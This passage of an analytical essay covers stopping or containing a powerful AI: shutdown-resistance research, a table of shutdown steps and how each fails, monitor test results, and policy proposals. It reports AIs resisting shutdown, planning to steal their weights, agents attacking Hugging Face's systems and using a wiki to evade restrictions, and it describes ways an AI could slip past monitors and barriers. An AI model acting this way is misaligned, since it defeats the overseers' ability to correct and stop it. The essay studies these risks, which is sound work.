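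A more practical objection is that Thornley's training method can make an agent perform worse. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a small game in which an agent collects coins. The game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. An agent trained by Thornley's method chooses at random between the short game and the long one, even if the long game offers a vastly larger prize. This weakness matters most in jobs where the AI has to arrange to keep running, and developers could have people do that instead.

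Thorstad also doubts that the underlying problem is as hard as the theorems suggest, because the theorems leave out the effect of asking an AI to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing would be dangerous, so even an AI that cared about people imperfectly would have a reason to comply. He adds that in one set of experiments, clearer instructions removed the resistance to shutdown.

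This is a good reply if the AI cares about people at least a little, but it does not help with the wholly indifferent AI that the force-of-nature model describes. Such an AI would learn from the request only that someone was about to press the button.

### Why people might not pull the plug

A system can be hard to switch off even if it does nothing to resist. It may become dangerous faster than people can react, or without anyone noticing. Engineers build important services to keep running when any one machine fails or loses power. Copies can spread to computers that nobody is watching. Some systems also have defences, such as weapons, propaganda or a good legal team. Most of these obstacles could arise with a force of nature that plans nothing, since a computer worm can already be fast, hard to spot and widely copied. A system that plans could also create them on purpose.

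Dependence is perhaps the most likely obstacle because it can develop simply from an AI working well. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on an AI, switching it off will harm innocent people, who will have good reason to object. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that using one could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for that disruption. Some users may also grow attached to an AI as a companion and oppose a shutdown for its sake.

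The more an economy depends on an AI, the stronger the evidence the people in charge need to justify switching it off. Suppose an AI might cause $1 trillion of damage, and that switching it off would prevent the damage but cost $10 billion. Switching it off is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of disaster is above 1%. If the economy comes to depend on the AI and the cost of switching it off rises to $100 billion, the chance has to be above 10%, even though the AI is no less dangerous than before.

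Companies may also explain the evidence away. If Anyone Builds It argues that companies have already seen AIs plan to steal their own weights and kept them online, reasoning that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Either explanation may have been correct in a given case, but a company that earns money from an AI has a reason to prefer them.

### The case for cutting the power

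The largest AIs run in big data centres that are easy to find and have owners who can cut the power. If an AI has not spread elsewhere, shutting down its computers will stop it, however intelligent it is.

Companies have also shown that they can withdraw a widely used AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and finished restoring access on 1 July. This is good evidence that a company can stop supplying a model, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a model that was working against it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems that summer, Hugging Face stopped the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to them.

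*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps, in order of escalation, that people in the United States could take to stop an AI that had escaped its operators' control, and how each could fail.

| Step | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
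| Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the building's computers | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| Force network companies to cut the connection | Internet and data centre companies | They miss one of the connections |
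| Cut the electricity | Power company or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Backup power is a serious obstacle to shutting down an AI by cutting its electricity. In two recent incidents, it kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly enough. Finding the right building may be difficult too, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, which means many smaller sites could host a copy.

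They think cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI that runs on known hardware and can't be stopped through its software. It would probably fail against an AI that could set itself up elsewhere before anyone gave the order. A capable AI could also cause several of the failures in the table at once by deceiving its operators, falsifying its records and persuading people not to act.

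The law does little to settle who should stop an AI. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents from several countries and found binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but had not happened, the technical means were usually missing for AI agents, and legal authority was usually missing for informational and economic harms. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, adds that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would use them, when, or what they would shut off.

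Shutting down or restarting an AI may stop it in some incidents but not in others. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that operators could disconnect anything from one chip to an entire data centre. Disconnecting less hardware does less collateral damage but requires operators to know more precisely where the AI is running. If an agent had escaped without its operators noticing, they might need several broad shutdowns at once.

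### Emergency stops in September 2026

AI companies were building emergency stops by September 2026, but no single switch could shut an AI down, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains. OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face attack. An AI monitor reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and it wants shutdown in severe cases to become fully automatic.

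The 30-minute rule is sensible because uncertainty about whether an agent is dangerous is enough to pause it. But the rule only helps if the monitor raises an alarm, and an agent that kept its plans out of its written reasoning might never trigger one.

Anthropic was concentrating on detection. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring system was tested on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It caught eight of them every time and never detected 20 of the others. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

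MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. It lets an operator stop a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible if the agent can act only through those credentials, but not if it has obtained others.

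In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence would stop anything running on them. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that every such chip included the mechanism, and it would not stop an AI that could run on older chips.

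## How each model would change the design of containment

The nature of a superintelligence determines what a barrier around it would have to withstand, and whether barriers are the best place to put the effort. An engineer who designs a flood wall can consult records of past floods, but the designer of a bank vault has to allow for people who will study the vault and attack it where it is weakest.

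### Hazards and opponents

Anderson and Needham (1995) drew this distinction for computer security in *Programming Satan's Computer*. Most programmers have to cope with "Murphy's computer", which goes wrong at random. Satan's computer is a network controlled by an enemy who can alter any message and will make the system fail at the worst possible moment. In his foreword to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, Schneier (2001) adds that such an enemy keeps trying.

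One of Britain's largest banks learned from a fraud how deliberate attack differs from random failure. It stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the customer's card, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's mainframes were busy overnight. Because nothing tied the PIN to the account number, a thief with a card-rewriting machine didn't need to break the encryption. He put other people's account numbers on his own card and withdrew their money with his own PIN. Random damage to a card would almost never have had that result.

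Flaws of this kind can stay hidden for years in very short programs. Anderson and Needham studied protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages, often only two to five. In 1978, Needham helped design a protocol that let two computers prove their identities to each other. Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe noticed that an attacker could sit between them, pass their messages along, and convince one computer that he was the other. Anderson and Needham compare this to a trick in postal chess, where a weak player plays White against one grandmaster and Black against another, and copies each one's moves to the other.

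The probability that containment fails can differ enormously between a hazard and an opponent. Suppose a box has three barriers, each of which fails on 1% of random challenges. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all three barriers share a flaw, such as a bug in software they all run on. If one random challenge in 10,000 triggers the bug, this adds only five in a million to the risk from each challenge. But an opponent who searches well enough to find any such flaw can trigger it at will, so the risk of escape is at least 5%, or 50,000 times the original estimate. A fourth barrier running on the same software would leave that 5% unchanged. The builders would do better to make the barriers differ, so that they are less likely to share a flaw.

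Even barriers with no common flaw give less protection against an opponent than against random attempts. Suppose the three barriers are filters that each independently let through 1% of harmful messages. Out of ten million possible harmful messages, about ten will get past all three. Someone sending messages at random would need about a million attempts, and the guards would see nearly all of them fail. An opponent with its own copies of the filters could test messages in private and send only one that works.

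Natural hazards can also defeat several safeguards through a shared flaw. The 2011 tsunami disabled most of the Fukushima nuclear plant's backup generators because the same water could reach them. But a tsunami doesn't search for weaknesses, as a superintelligence might, so taking the comparison with a force of nature literally would understate what barriers must do.

Designers can plan for an opponent without believing that the AI is one. Yudkowsky's warning against the adversarial attitude allows such precautions, and a barrier that can stop a clever enemy will usually stop an accident too. Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from programming "Satan's computer", where an adversary causes the faults, would help people program "Murphy's computer", where faults happen by chance.

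Their main lesson is to be explicit. When a card in a satellite television box sends a key for decoding the signal, it should also identify the request it is answering, the customer who may use the key, and the programme and date the key is for. Similarly, an AI agent's permission might specify that this agent may read this file for this task until five o'clock, which would leave an opponent much less to reuse.

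### Preventing the flood

People who think nobody could stop a superintelligence once it escaped focus on what happens before then. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it would be as mindless as a flood, but they agree that it could be neither persuaded nor contained. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the work. If anyone did eventually build a superintelligence, they would have to get its aims right before it became powerful enough to resist correction.

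The main objection to a ban is that it would not hold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Limiting AI to a few developers would also create single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

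These difficulties are serious, and a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce, but building a superintelligence could still be lethal. Getting its aims right beforehand is also a problem, because nobody can yet reliably check what aims training has produced.

### Making a deal with an agent

If a superintelligence can understand reasons and keep agreements, people have options they would not have with a flood. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AIs some legal rights for the sake of human safety. Their argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory.

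Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans and an AI each get a payoff of 3 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. The AI does better by attacking whatever humans do, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if they don't attack and 1 rather than 0 if they do. Humans can reason the same way, so both sides attack and end up with 1, although both would have preferred peace.

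Salib and Goldstein think that rights to own property, make contracts and sue could change this by letting humans and AIs trade repeatedly. If trade adds 1 a year to each side's payoff for five years, peace is worth 3 + 5 = 8 to each, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But an AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking, so peace also depends on each side trusting the other to keep it.

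Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, also treats the AI as something that can respond to reasons. Anthropic mostly explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways instead of just giving it rules. For now, it asks Claude to put supporting human oversight ahead of its other ethical judgements, because training may have left Claude with flawed values. Anthropic says it doesn't want this priority to depend on Claude accepting the argument for it. That is sensible, since a model with flawed values might also judge the argument poorly.

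Like threats, bargains become less effective as the gap in power grows. If the AI in the example became strong enough to get 20 from an attack, five years of trade would no longer deter it. Legal rights would also let an AI use its money to rent computers and hire people. This would remove some of its reasons to escape, but it would also give the AI resources to use if it later turned against its trading partners. The approach therefore suits AIs that are roughly our equals better than a superintelligence.

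### Limiting what a tool can do

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to treat AI as a tool and keep control of it, as they have with electricity and the internet. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They want to prevent AI from gaining that power, whereas people who worry about superintelligence mostly assume that a capable AI will become powerful and try to make sure that it has good aims.

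Narayanan and Kapoor take many of their methods from existing engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires, so an agent that checks timesheets could read them but not pay anyone. Circuit breakers halt a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Designers can also make actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the reviewers would end up approving actions without checking them, or their company would lose business to a less careful rival.

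They also put the main defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can look for suspicious patterns in incoming mail. Better security at a power station helps against both human criminals and an AI with bad aims. They call the broader goal resilience, meaning that society can take a shock and limit the damage.

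Their optimism depends partly on two predictions. One is that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, a gatekeeper would be in much less danger than Yudkowsky's games suggest. The other is that organisations will not trust an AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran a factory.

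The robot example is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of an AI that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that defenders can examine a model's internals, but this advantage depends on how well defenders can interpret them.

Companies also seem less cautious than the prediction requires. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), observes that companies already give AI agents access to their most sensitive data and let them take critical actions, although nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights.

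Narayanan and Kapoor raise the most important objection themselves. They favour releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one, but acknowledge that such measures might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, which would work only if people recognised the danger early enough.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject after the attack on Hugging Face in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which sought a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers. By then, it had also emerged that OpenAI agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and had attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. These incidents strengthen the case for tighter access limits, since the agents did harm with access they should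 not have had. They also show that a leading developer failed to enforce such limits on its own systems.

### Building a system without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers avoid building agents. One part of their "Scientist AI" would suggest theories to explain its data and estimate how likely each theory is, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Its designers would try to give it no preferences about what happens in the world, so that it would lack the chess robot's reason to resist being switched off.

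Such a system could also act as a guard by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would do harm. Suppose it gives 70% weight to a theory that puts the chance of harm at 1%, and 30% weight to a theory that puts it at 20%. Its overall estimate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. If the limit were 2%, it would block the action, even though the more likely theory's estimate is below the limit.

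A good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly uses the predictor to find the action that would make the most money, then carries it out. The predictor itself would still have no goals, but the whole system would pursue money and might plan around anyone trying to stop it. Companies would have commercial reasons to build such systems.

The guard would have the same problem as the three filters. An agent that could consult it freely might search for a harmful plan that the guard wrongly classifies as safe. A Scientist AI might reduce the danger from one system, but the agents that other people build would still need to be controlled.

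### Who is responsible for a force of nature

Some critics have political objections to calling AI a force of nature. Nobody decides that there will be a hurricane, so the comparison can make AI's arrival look inevitable and distract attention from the companies building it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues more generally that the language of AI misdirects public concern and derails policy, whether it promises utopia or spreads panic about rogue minds.

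In arguing that nobody could stop powerful AI, Amodei once wrote that the recipe is so simple that the technology almost seems to "emerge spontaneously" from data and computation. But in November 2026 he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. He can consistently hold that somebody will build powerful AI and that its builders can still make it more or less dangerous, though the first claim is convenient for a company that wants to keep building.

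The objection applies to using the comparison to predict whether superintelligence will arrive. It is much weaker against using the comparison to predict how a superintelligence would behave once built. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people could not control a superintelligence, but they treat its arrival as a choice and conclude that nobody should build one.

People can be held liable for damage done by a natural force, even though the force has no motive. In the English case of Rylands v Fletcher, water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. In 1868 the House of Lords held the mill owner liable, although he had not been personally careless. Under the rule in that case, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto his land and keeps it there is generally liable for the damage if it escapes. A superintelligence would resemble the reservoir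 more than a storm in this respect, because somebody would have chosen to build it and keep it running.

### Proposals in late 2026

Nadella's October 2026 proposal combines the tool approach with precautions suited to an opponent. He recommends that companies treat AI models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because anyone with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He says companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised. They should put the controls on what it can do outside the model, where it can't tamper with them, and keep a record of every significant action that people can read. Authorised staff should also be able to stop a model mid-task.

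He warns against letting one opaque model watch another inside an opaque system, which he calls "nested black boxes". He wants companies to use a variety of models so that none has to verify its own work. The example of the three barriers supports this, but models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and so may share some flaws.

Comparing an AI with an employee also has limits. Companies deter dishonest employees with the threat of dismissal or prison, which might mean little to an AI, and a superintelligence, unlike any employee, would be far cleverer than the whole security department. Nadella sets aside the problem of giving models good aims. His precautions would help with current agents whatever their aims are, but a superintelligence might be able to defeat the barriers those precautions depend on.

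*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. One reason is that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, so its abilities could grow faster than anyone's understanding of it. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similarly bad aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

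Amodei describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. This relies on the human model more than the evidence justifies, since METR found that many of the agents that volunteered thought they had little left to lose. But his forecast doesn't depend on their being fanatical, because stronger agents that behaved the same way for more ordinary reasons would do just as much damage.

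His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

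Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with such evaluators by November. Amodei then proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.

This plan comes closest to shaping an AI's aims before it has power, but it does not include the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Amodei thinks slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. He argues that even an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. Under MIRI's forecast, the delay would help only if researchers solved alignment in that time.

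Governments have so far asked for less. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, so the accord does not apply only to systems far beyond human ability. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), which are ordinary tools of corporate governance.

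The accord treats AI as an ordinary technology, but it falls short of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe how steamboat and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and argue that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs of their carelessness. A voluntary promise doesn't impose those costs, and a company can drop it when a rival pulls ahead. Hiscott and Hendrycks also describe Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement would limit companies whether or not they volunteered.
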